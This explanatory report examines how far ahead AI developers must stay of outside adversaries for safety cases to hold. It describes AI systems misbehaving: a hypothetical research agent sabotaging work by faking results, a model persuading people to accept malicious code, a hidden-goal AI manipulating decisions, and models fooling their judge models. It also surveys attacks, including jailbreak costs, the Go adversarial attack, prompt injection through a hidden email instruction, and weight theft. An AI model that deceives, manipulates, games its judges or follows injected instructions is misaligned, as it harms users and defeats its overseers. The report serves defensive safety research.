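# How large a capability lead must AI safety arguments assume over outside adversaries?

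## What does a safety argument assume about outside attackers?

A safety argument is a reasoned case that a particular AI system, used in a particular way, will not cause serious harm. Developers of advanced AI rely on these arguments when deciding whether to release a model. Many of the arguments hold only while nobody outside the developer can use equally capable AI to attack the system or the people and programs that oversee it, or to steal its secrets. The capability lead is how far the system and its defenders are ahead of those outsiders. If the lead is too small, an argument that was sound when it was written can become unsound even if the system has not changed.

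A safety case is the formal written version of a safety argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. Each one uses evidence to support a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to frontier AI, the most capable models in existence at a given date, and requires developers to state their assumptions and the conditions under which the argument is valid. This requirement matters because, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), existing safety techniques such as capability tests rest on arguments that remain implicit.

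An AI system faces people who want its protections to fail and whose tools improve every year, whereas engineers have decades of records on reactor hazards such as earthquakes and tired operators. An outside adversary is a person, group, state or AI outside the developer's system that searches for ways to make those protections fail. A threat model describes who these adversaries are, what they want, what resources they have and how their attacks would lead to harm.

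### Attack from outside and attack from within

Outside attack is a separate danger from misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI's tendency to act against what people intend or value. A misaligned system needs no intruder to cause harm. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* accordingly divides the developer's work into security, which guards against theft and sabotage of the models; safeguards, which prevent dangerous use; and alignment, which keeps the models from causing harm on their own.

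Outsiders can still misuse an AI system that is aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a system that reliably follows human instructions, as its makers hoped, which makes it useful to anyone who gets past its weak resistance to misuse. Corrigibility, the property that lets people correct a system after building it, has the same drawback, because it also lets an intruder redirect the system.

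The two dangers also differ in what a developer can measure. A developer can test its own possibly misaligned system before release, though imperfectly, but the abilities of outside adversaries depend partly on models that other organizations have not finished building.

### Where the assumption enters

Suppose a company releases an AI assistant on January 1 and plans to keep it in service unchanged for a year. The assistant knows enough biology and computer security to be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the company adds misuse safeguards: training that makes it refuse harmful requests, classifiers (smaller models that block suspicious questions and answers), and account bans. Before release, a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, tries every attack then known. Every attack fails, and the company concludes in its safety case that outsiders cannot get dangerous help from the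 assistant. On July 1, a rival releases an equally capable model.

The test results in the safety case are all still true on July 1, but the tests covered only attacks that people had found by January with the tools of that time. An outsider can now set the rival's model to look for attacks that nobody has tried. The assistant might well withstand them, but the company has no evidence either way. The argument always needed the further premise that no adversary would reach parity (equally capable AI on both sides) before the end of the year, and that premise is now false.

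Published frameworks divide this premise into separate claims. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to justify claims about the setting in which a system will run, such as that its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are secure from human actors. To argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, a developer must also show that its red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues concede that this is hard to show, since users may later build software around the model that the red team never thought of. An argument that the model behaves well under pressure has a similar weakness, because after release users may collectively put more effort into jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards) than the evaluators did. For such reasons, the safety case covers only a fixed deployment window,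 and auditors should revoke their approval if new evidence invalidates the case.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers only novices with less than $30,000. It assumes that the red team is more competent than these novices, and it gives the developer one month to repair a failing safeguard.

The red team stands in for the real attackers, so the safety argument depends heavily on how well it matches them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them, because a bad actor might put in much more effort. This adds a safety margin, but its size is unknown. In the red-teaming exercise behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's study of classifier safeguards, participants collected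 their payout once they had extracted half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The study acknowledges that stronger incentives could have produced stronger attacks.

A premise about outsiders can also be false from the start. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in a 2026 risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and outside vendors had vetted them. The classifiers offered no protection against attackers using those platforms, however well they resisted attacks in tests.

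### Three units for a lead

Months are the most natural unit for measuring a capability lead. The rival in the example is six months behind. This is its diffusion lag, the time between the first actor having a capability and a given class of outsiders having it. A lead in months is easy to compare with the exposure period, which is how long something must stay protected before the developer can replace it or it no longer matters. However, a six-month lead is a larger capability gap when progress is fast than when it is slow.

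Capability scores avoid that problem by placing both sides' models on a common scale. Bengio and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Such a number is useful for comparing models in general, but it may not accurately predict how well a model finds flaws in a particular safeguard.

Attack effort is the time, money, computation or number of attempts that an adversary needs to defeat a protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it in the working time of expert attackers. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, every system tested had a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures attack effort in dollars. Its *Introducing the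 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

These units can give quite different answers. FAR.AI tested leading models from the same season, which would be nearly level if a lead were counted in months, but the cost of breaking them varied by more than a hundredfold. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. According to AISI, robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defenses, and a more capable system can even be easier to attack if its defenses have not kept up.

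The company in the example could therefore be six months ahead of everyone in general ability and still lose to somebody with an easy, specialized attack and no advanced AI. Some of the attacks that worked for FAR.AI used building blocks that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. A specialized attacker also has to beat only one component. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the successful attackers mostly exploited the study's grading of answers, which was weaker than the safeguards.

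Attack effort is also a limited measure because it depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI's headline prices are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Four classes of adversary

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organization RAND, sorts attackers by their resources on a five-step scale. Each step describes the people, time and budget behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the theft of research know-how. For safety arguments, four classes of adversary are enough, as long as the argument also considers which AI each class can use.

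| Adversary | Resources for one operation | AI within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | One person for days or weeks; up to $1,000 for RAND's amateur, under $30,000 in the misuse safety case | Public assistants, open-weight models |
| Criminal group | About ten professionals for several months; up to $1 million | The same, plus access through stolen accounts |
| Rival company | Similar to a criminal group for espionage; far more for its own research | Its own models, including unreleased ones |
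| State | From 100 people for a year with $10 million to 1,000 people for years with $1 billion | Any of these, and possibly stolen models |

RAND ranks industrial espionage at the same level as criminal syndicates. That is reasonable for theft, but it overlooks that a rival AI company, unlike a syndicate, may reach parity through its own research. It can also try to catch up by distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven areas of harm, and an illicit distillation case was the only one in the report to involve Anthropic's most capable models.

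Attack effort is hardest to estimate in dollars for states, and a dollar figure means little against them. RAND warns that a state that has already built its tools pays far less for one more attack than the full development cost suggests, and that most operations by such attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

The attacker classes have also become closer in capability. Anthropic describes a political activist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator who each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. RAND set the headcounts for its classes in 2024, and AI agents now do part of the work those people would have done.

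A system's lead differs for each class of adversary, so a claim to be six months ahead is incomplete without a named adversary. Suppose the rival in the example finished its model two months before releasing it. The company's lead over the rival was then four months, while its lead over criminals and novices was at least six. Its lead over a state that had secretly copied the assistant's weights might be zero, and the company would not know.

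### Open-weight and closed models

How much the novice gains on July 1 depends on how the rival releases its model. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, whereas anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it and modify it.

If the rival's model is closed, an attacker who wants its help must get past the rival's safeguards, and the rival can monitor use, ban accounts and fix weaknesses for everybody at once. None of this works for an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily and that the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. All four classes then reach parity on the same day, or as soon as they can pay for the hardware to run the model. Attackers may also be able to find vulnerabilities in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones. This is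 a near-term concern, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

A closed model can lose its protection if it is stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centers may not be able to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

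Whether the weights are open matters for the defended system too. If the company had released its assistant with open weights, its safety case could hardly have relied on refusal training and classifiers. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals and that users can switch off the monitoring models.

### Required lead and available lead

The required lead is the lead the defender must have for a safety argument to hold. It varies with the argument, depending on how long the system stays exposed, how often the developer retests it and how fast the developer can make repairs. The available lead is the lead the defender actually has, which depends largely on what others build, publish and steal.

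The company planned to keep the assistant in service for twelve months without further testing, so the safety case had a required lead of twelve months. The available lead over the rival's customers was six months, so the argument covered only the first half of the year. If the company instead tested the assistant every three months against the best attacking AI at the time, and could repair or withdraw it within one month of a bad result, the required lead would be about four months, which is less than the six available.

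The comparison also works for attack effort. Suppose FAR.AI's tools had found no universal jailbreak for the assistant below $14,000. That is well above the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur and far below the $1 million of a criminal group. The result would support the company's safety argument against the amateur, but it would not settle whether the argument holds against the criminal group.

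## Which safety schemes fail if an attacker catches up?

The required lead varies between schemes because each gives outsiders a different target, such as a person's judgment, a monitoring model or a file of secret weights. Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four families: inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), control (it could not do so given the restrictions around it), trustworthiness (it could but reliably will not), and deference (credible AI advisers say it is safe). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these families in order as AI becomes more powerful. If they are right, safety arguments will increasingly depend on a lead, since outsiders can try to fool monitors, human judges and AI advisers.

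### Human approval and debate

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kinds of answers the raters prefer. This works only if the raters judge honestly and well. An outsider could pose as a rater or mislead genuine ones, and a large rating operation is hard to police.

Raters also become less reliable once the work is too difficult for them to check. Debate is one proposed remedy. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base a safety case on this method. It considers a hypothetical AI agent, slightly better than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

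The agent works in an offline data center. Developers send it questions, let it run for perhaps 12 hours (replacing one to two weeks of human work), receive something like a research paper, and reset the data center. They must defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers, that continued debate training during use keeps the error rate low, and that the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

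The last claim restricts the safety case to low-stakes use, in which it takes many bad decisions to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, that grows in proportion to

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the share of answers the trained agent still gets wrong. The left-hand term covers mistakes that retraining corrects and grows more slowly than T, while the right-hand term covers mistakes that the judges never catch and grows in proportion to T.

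An attacker who can mislead the judges raises ε′. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions and the developer retrains it after every 10. Ignoring constant factors, the correctable mistakes cause a total loss of up to 1,000ρ. With an ε′ of 1%, the uncaught mistakes add 100ρ. If an outsider finds a type of argument that fools the judges and ε′ rises to 20%, the loss from uncaught mistakes rises to 2,000ρ. Retraining more often would not reduce that loss, because the same misled judges would supply the corrections.

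Buhl and colleagues do not analyze such an attack. They argue that the setting is low-stakes "assuming sufficient security in the environment implementation". They expect random judging errors to cancel out over the course of training, but systematic errors, such as those caused by shared biases or appeals to emotion, would remain. An outsider with equally capable AI could use it to search for these errors. The offline data center would make them hard to exploit from outside, but the outsider could still reach the developers who ask the questions and the people whose judgment the system imitates.

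Those people are plausible targets. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) examines how AI could persuade staff at leading AI companies to make decisions that weaken the containment or oversight of AI. It cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to convince people involved in an open-source project to accept malicious code. There, the persuader was the model being tested, but an outsider's AI could approach the same kind of people.

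In low-stakes use, a developer who discovers that someone has misled the judges can throw away the affected results and retrain. In high-stakes use, according to Buhl and colleagues, two of the four claims fail because a few errors are enough for a catastrophe and training during use comes too late to prevent it. They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques, even for low-stakes use.

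### Helper models that supervise other models

Because people are slow and expensive, developers hand much of the judging to other models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) warned about this reliance on "helper" models, which train or check the "main" system that acts in the world. Most alignment proposals use helpers, so a flaw in the helper becomes a flaw in the proposal.

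FAR.AI rated the proposals by whether the main system could exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to. It rated debate and training on a learned model of human approval as high risk, because training rewards the main system for any weakness it finds in the judge. It rated auditing tools as low to medium risk, because the main system normally gains nothing in training by fooling them.

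The main evidence comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to attack the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. A later attacker won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions. KataGo's strength at ordinary Go gave it little protection against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

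FAR.AI worried less about outsiders than about the main system. It thought developers could protect an immature system from bad actors by keeping it off the network or restricting its users, whereas a helper has to interact with the system it supervises. But it gave a 35% chance that nobody would ever work out how to make AI systems robust to attack. In that case, states with their own AI could trick even a well-intentioned system into acting against people's interests. FAR.AI saw a few ways this might stabilize, including mutual deterrence and agreements between AI systems. One system might also gain a lead decisive enough to defend itself against everyone else, but this would concentrate power dangerously.

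Later work mostly supports the warning about helpers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI judges perform close to chance when they assess the outputs of models under attack. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that weaknesses in open models often carry over to closed ones, so an attacker can practice on an open model without using the target.

It is less clear that a large capability lead keeps a helper model from being fooled. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a judge model approved their answers. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Larger judges from the same family resisted better. Late in training, the smallest accepted 99% of the same model's wrong answers and the largest accepted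 47%. However, the size of the capability gap did not predict how quickly a judge was fooled. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. The models were also tiny, and the pressure on the judges came from training rather than an outside attacker. Still, the result fits AISI's finding that general capability explains little of the difference in robustness between models.

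If an attacker fools a helper model, how easily the developer can repair the damage depends on the helper's job. A monitor may be quick to replace. But if a judge was fooled while training another model, the developer has to find out which of its judgments were bad and then retrain the model that learned from them. A deference argument has a further weakness, because a flaw in one AI adviser casts doubt on every system it has vouched for. One response is security amplification, which tries to build a system that is harder to attack than the models it consists of.

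### Misuse safeguards on a closed model

Outsiders reach these safeguards through the same interface as other customers, as often as their budget and account bans allow. The safety argument holds only if finding a jailbreak takes an attacker more time or money than it takes the developer to find and fix weaknesses.

An attacker whose AI is as capable as the protected model can use that AI to search for jailbreaks. But if it has the same dangerous knowledge and no safeguards, the attacker can ask it directly and ignore the protected model. The safeguards therefore matter most when outsiders have AI that is good at attacking but cannot itself supply what they want. Once their AI can supply it, a jailbreak still proves the safety case wrong, but it adds less danger.

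*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that closed models are comparatively easy to repair because the developer can patch or withdraw them. A patch stops further leaks, but the attacker keeps any instructions already obtained. This is why the misuse safety case gives so much weight to the time between a safeguard's failure and its repair.

### Secret weights and untampered training data

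Control arguments are based on the restrictions around a system, which may itself be dangerous. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example whose premises include that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities, and that nobody will steal its weights.

A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's monitors, access limits and human reviewers. Theft also immediately gives the attacker a model as capable as the developer's, which the attacker can use to rehearse attacks on the original and on any helper model that shares its weaknesses. The developer can secure its next model but cannot recover the stolen one, so a single successful theft by a capable state permanently defeats the safety argument.

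Tampering with training data is easier to reverse, at least in principle. A developer that has kept an earlier version of the model and a record of its training data can retrain without the corrupted material. But the developer has to recognize that material first, and an attacker with equally capable AI could probably make it look more ordinary. Continuous training increases this risk. FAR.AI noted that a system that learns during use can spot an attack and adapt to it, but also gives attackers some influence over what it learns. The debate safety case relies on this kind of training, which is another reason for its offline data center.

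### Assistants that advise people

Even if every safeguard described so far holds and people have honest, loyal AI assistants, other people's AI can still talk to them. In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai described two problems that he thought AI safety researchers were neglecting. One is that aligned AI may corrupt its users' values by accident. It might give people so much power so fast that their moral development cannot keep up, or sincerely offer them extremely persuasive but wrong philosophical arguments. This can happen without an adversary, so a capability lead does not prevent it.

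Dai's other problem is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve someone else, which he thought favors the attacker. Success at manipulation is easy to measure, because the manipulator can check whether the target has changed their mind, and AI is good at learning whatever it can measure. A defending AI must tell manipulation apart from useful information, and there is no obvious test for that. It could cut its user off from all outside contact, but the user would then stop learning from other people. If Dai is right, the defender needs a capability lead just to offset the attacker's advantage.

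When Dai wrote this, there was little evidence that AI could out-argue capable people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments testing whether it can, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

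The human persuaders were strong and had good reason to try. They included 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion further than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
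|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours practicing against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They remained 4.1 points behind. The AI's messages had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

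This suggests that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unconstrained and 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

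When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may have no advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. A safety team at an AI company should be harder to persuade than these volunteers, and it can insist on short messages and time to think. But an attacker may need to persuade just one employee, once, to grant access or approve a change, so the effect would not have to last.

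*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI adviser can protect people from manipulation by another AI. In the experiment, 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire, which fund to invest in and which files to let a coding agent open. An AI with a hidden goal steered them to its preferred choice 65.4% of the time. When an adviser read the conversation and sent the person private warnings, the rate fell to 30.4%. The adviser was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, and weaker advisers also helped in a much larger set of simulated conversations. With the adviser present, there were also false alarms, and people followed the good advice of honest assistants 8.6 percentage points less often.

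These results are limited evidence against the view that a defender always needs a lead. The manipulator still won almost a third of the time. The adviser could also work out the better answer to each decision from the facts, such as which candidate was stronger, but Dai was concerned with people's values, where no such answer exists. And the manipulator never saw the warnings, whereas a real attacker could practice against the same adviser.

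Attackers also have reason to target an adviser of this kind. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of a similar tool, describes it as a second layer of persuasion, which someone with bad incentives could use to steer the people it protects. The study also found that people who trust AI more are easier to manipulate and less aware of being manipulated. It is doubtful that the damage could be repaired, because although opinions may drift back, a person whose values have changed may not think anything is wrong.

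### Systems that are unable to cause harm

Inability arguments, unlike the other schemes, seem to hold even if an attacker catches up. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes them as aiming to prove that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way. If that is true, stealing or jailbreaking the model gives an attacker nothing dangerous, and it hardly matters how capable the attacker's own AI is.

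The best evidence that developers can build such a model comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, which was more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and it took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

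However, O'Brien and colleagues found that the models could still understand and use the missing knowledge when it was supplied from outside, for example through a search tool. No defense in the study withstood an attack that combined outside information with further training.

An attacker can also get missing capabilities from another AI. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked models to write code with deliberate security flaws. Llama 2 70B, an open model, was willing but succeeded at most about 3% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused. Used together, they succeeded 43% of the time without anyone bypassing Claude's safeguards. Success generally rose when either model was replaced by a better one. Because any new release elsewhere could create new risks, Jones and colleagues advise developers to keep testing a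 model for as long as it is in use. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) shows that an open model can also gain dangerous abilities by training on a stronger model's harmless answers, and then keep them without the stronger model's help.

Proving that a model lacks a capability is difficult in any case, partly because the tests assume that the model is doing its best. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that behavioral tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision when nobody understands how the model works. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the unresolved concern that added tools and memory might give a system a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

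Inability arguments depend less on a lead, but they still depend on one to some extent. They require that nothing within the attacker's reach can supply what the model lacks, though the model need not be ahead of the attacker's AI. This condition can stop being true the day another company releases a product. The developer can then withdraw a closed model, but the argument for an open-weight model has to hold for as long as copies exist.

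| Scheme | Assumed limit on the attacker | Can the developer repair a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval or debate | Cannot systematically mislead the judges or get into the training environment | Yes in low-stakes use, by discarding results and retraining; in high-stakes use the harm may come first |
| Helper models | Cannot find inputs that the helper misjudges | Quickly for a monitor; by retraining for a model that learned from the helper |
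| Misuse safeguards on a closed model | Cannot find jailbreaks faster than the developer fixes them | Yes, but help already given stays with the attacker |
| Secret weights | Cannot steal a copy | No |
| Untampered training data | Cannot plant material that the developer overlooks | Yes, if the developer can identify the material and has a clean earlier version |
| AI advisers for people facing persuasion | Cannot out-persuade a person who has the adviser's help | Partly: opinions may recover, but some decisions are final |
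| Inability, closed model | Has no tool that supplies the missing ability | Yes, by withdrawing the model |
| Inability, open-weight model | Never obtains such a tool | No |

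## Can an AI system be made secure against attackers as capable as itself?

Most of these schemes need a lead because a capable enough attacker may find flaws that the developer missed. If developers could build systems that hold up against equally capable attackers, the required lead would fall to about zero, and only an attacker more capable than the defender would threaten the safety argument.

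In 2016, Wei Dai and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated this question in the comments on an essay by Christiano, which argued that controlling AI and securing it are basically the same problem. Dai hoped this was wrong, because it would mean that a safe AI has to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

### The parity standard

Christiano answered that it depends on the adversary. He would be happy with security against adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. He argued that a strong enough attacker can always break in physically, and that an attacker much smarter than the defender can probably do something similar through software. Ordinary security flaws are a problem because people can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

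The comparison with physical force is the weaker part of this argument. A good cipher takes very little computation to use, yet even a brilliant attacker would need an impractical amount to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that classical computer security rates a system by this "work factor", the computing effort an attack requires. Christiano's standard may therefore be too modest for some components. It is more reasonable for components that exercise judgment, since nobody knows how to make one as hard to break as a cipher.

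The standard also depends on whose computing power counts. A state with ten times the developer's computing power might build a better AI than the developer can, even if both know the same techniques. A system that withstands only the developer's own best AI would then not be secure against that state.

### Dai's two objections

Dai did not see how limiting the adversary made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system, and he thought both would fail: proving that it is secure, and finding its flaws before the attacker does.

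A security proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do. Dai doubted that anyone could formally define "no smarter than the best AI" and then use the definition to make a proof easier. He was probably right about the definition, but some proofs don't need it, because they allow the attacker to be arbitrarily clever and restrict what its input can affect.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) takes this approach with AI agents that read untrusted text. In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and the email contains a hidden instruction to fetch a web address with that number in it, which would reveal the number to the attacker. A separate program called a monitor prevents this by withdrawing the agent's web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text.

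Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing the imaginary one would not. A computer-checked proof shows that permanently withdrawing every tool a hidden instruction could use guarantees this. The proof holds for any plan and any wording of the email, as long as each hidden instruction triggers a single action and when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

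This guarantee requires no capability lead, but it is narrow. If the monitor withdraws the email tool, the agent cannot reply to what it has read. The proof covers only leaks, not other damage from hidden instructions. The guarantee also depends on what the attacker can observe. In another example, Alice approves the exact wording of each reply. This is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but an attacker who can also time them may learn whether a secret matches the approved reply.

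Some designs have an isolated model read the untrusted text, so that the model in charge never sees it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that attackers can still fool the isolated model, and that its answer may pass the attackers' instructions on to other people. Proofs like Dongol's rely on limiting what a fooled model can do. They cannot show that a debate judge picked the right winner, because nobody has a formal definition of good judgment.

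Dai objected that bug-hunters cannot hope to stop adversaries even slightly smarter than themselves, who will find flaws they missed. Taken literally, this is too strong, because defenders can start earlier, search for longer and inspect the system from the inside, so a slightly smarter attacker might find nothing. The objection also does not address Christiano's standard, which requires security only against equally capable attackers.

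Dai made a stronger version of the point after Christiano named adversarial training as the only approach still in contention. In adversarial training, a red team looks for inputs that make a system fail, and the developer trains the system on them. Dai replied that a red team finds only the kinds of flaws its abilities let it find, and that another AI built with the same computing power might have different abilities and find other kinds. The attacks on KataGo support this, since a program trained with far less computing power found weaknesses that KataGo's own training had left in place. A defender with the same general capability as an attacker may therefore still miss flaws that the attacker will find.

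Dai added that a person has to teach the red team which outcomes count as catastrophic, and that some catastrophes will be too subtle for that person to recognize. Christiano admitted that he had no solution "or anything close", but he saw a possible third approach, which was to make flaws harder to reach without knowing what they are.

### Making attacks harder without finding the flaws

An AI that learns to imitate people, or to earn their approval, inherits their weaknesses. An argument that would trick a person would also trick a good imitation of that person. Christiano's proposal, security amplification, aims to remove these inherited weaknesses. He measures a system's security by how difficult it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly. Each round has two steps:

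1. Developers combine many copies of a system into a slower system that is harder to attack.
2. They train a fast model to imitate the slow one, and use it to start the next round.

The copies cannot achieve this by voting. Voting does little against a deliberate attack, because an argument that fools one copy will fool all the others. It does work against random mistakes, because different copies make them at different times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combined voting with very small subtasks to complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake, when an error rate of 1% per step would normally end the attempt after about 100 steps. Christiano calls this reliability amplification.

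Christiano's alternative, which he calls meta-execution, is to divide up the input so that no copy of the model sees all of it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In the divided system, one copy sees only the word "not", another only "playing" and another only "solitaire". Other copies work out what the phrase means by asking these three about their words. Sending the phrase no longer works, so the attacker must get the copies to produce it themselves while they work on an answer. The copies can make this unlikely by varying their wording at random. The defender never has to learn which phrase is dangerous, so Dai's objection to bug-hunting does not apply.

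Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attack takes an hour to find. Thirty rounds that each add an hour would raise this to 31 hours, but thirty that each double it would raise it to more than 120,000 years. Multiplication also makes a capability lead less important. An attacker whose AI searches a thousand times faster cancels only about ten doublings, which the defender could make up with ten more rounds.

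Christiano thought the process could probably start only from a system that is already fairly secure. If random questions often make a model fail, many of the pieces will make it fail too.

### When are the pieces safer than the whole?

To argue that splitting a question makes it safer, Christiano needed a measure of complexity. Imagine asking a well-meaning person to pick a question at random. Sometimes they type random letters or ask about an event in their life. Half the time they think of some other question and pick one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. The probability that this process produces a particular question Q is µ(Q), and the question's complexity is

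k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is in bits, and each extra bit means that the question is half as likely to come up.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that makes a single copy misbehave, and k⁰ the level at which questions become too simple to split. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, as the scheme requires, the copies can keep splitting any question until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, and therefore safe. An attack on the whole group would have to be more complex than kᴬ, and the next round would start from this higher level.

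For this to work, the pieces must actually be simpler than the question they came from. Christiano's reason for expecting this is that many questions lead to the same piece. "When did this happen?" might come up in deciding whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. Each of these larger questions adds to the chance of drawing the piece at random. If every question splits into N pieces, then

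µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Here Q′ is the piece and the Qᵢ are the larger questions that lead to it. The sum is divided by N because the person picks one of N pieces, and by 2 because they use this method only half the time.

Suppose N is 16 and 100 different questions, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, lead to the same piece. The probability of the piece is more than 100 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 32, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so its complexity is below 31.6 bits, compared with 33.2 for each larger question. If only 20 questions led to the piece, the formula would not guarantee any reduction. For a guaranteed reduction, the piece has to leave out about five bits of information about which question it came from. An attacker would therefore want a question whose pieces reveal most of the whole question.

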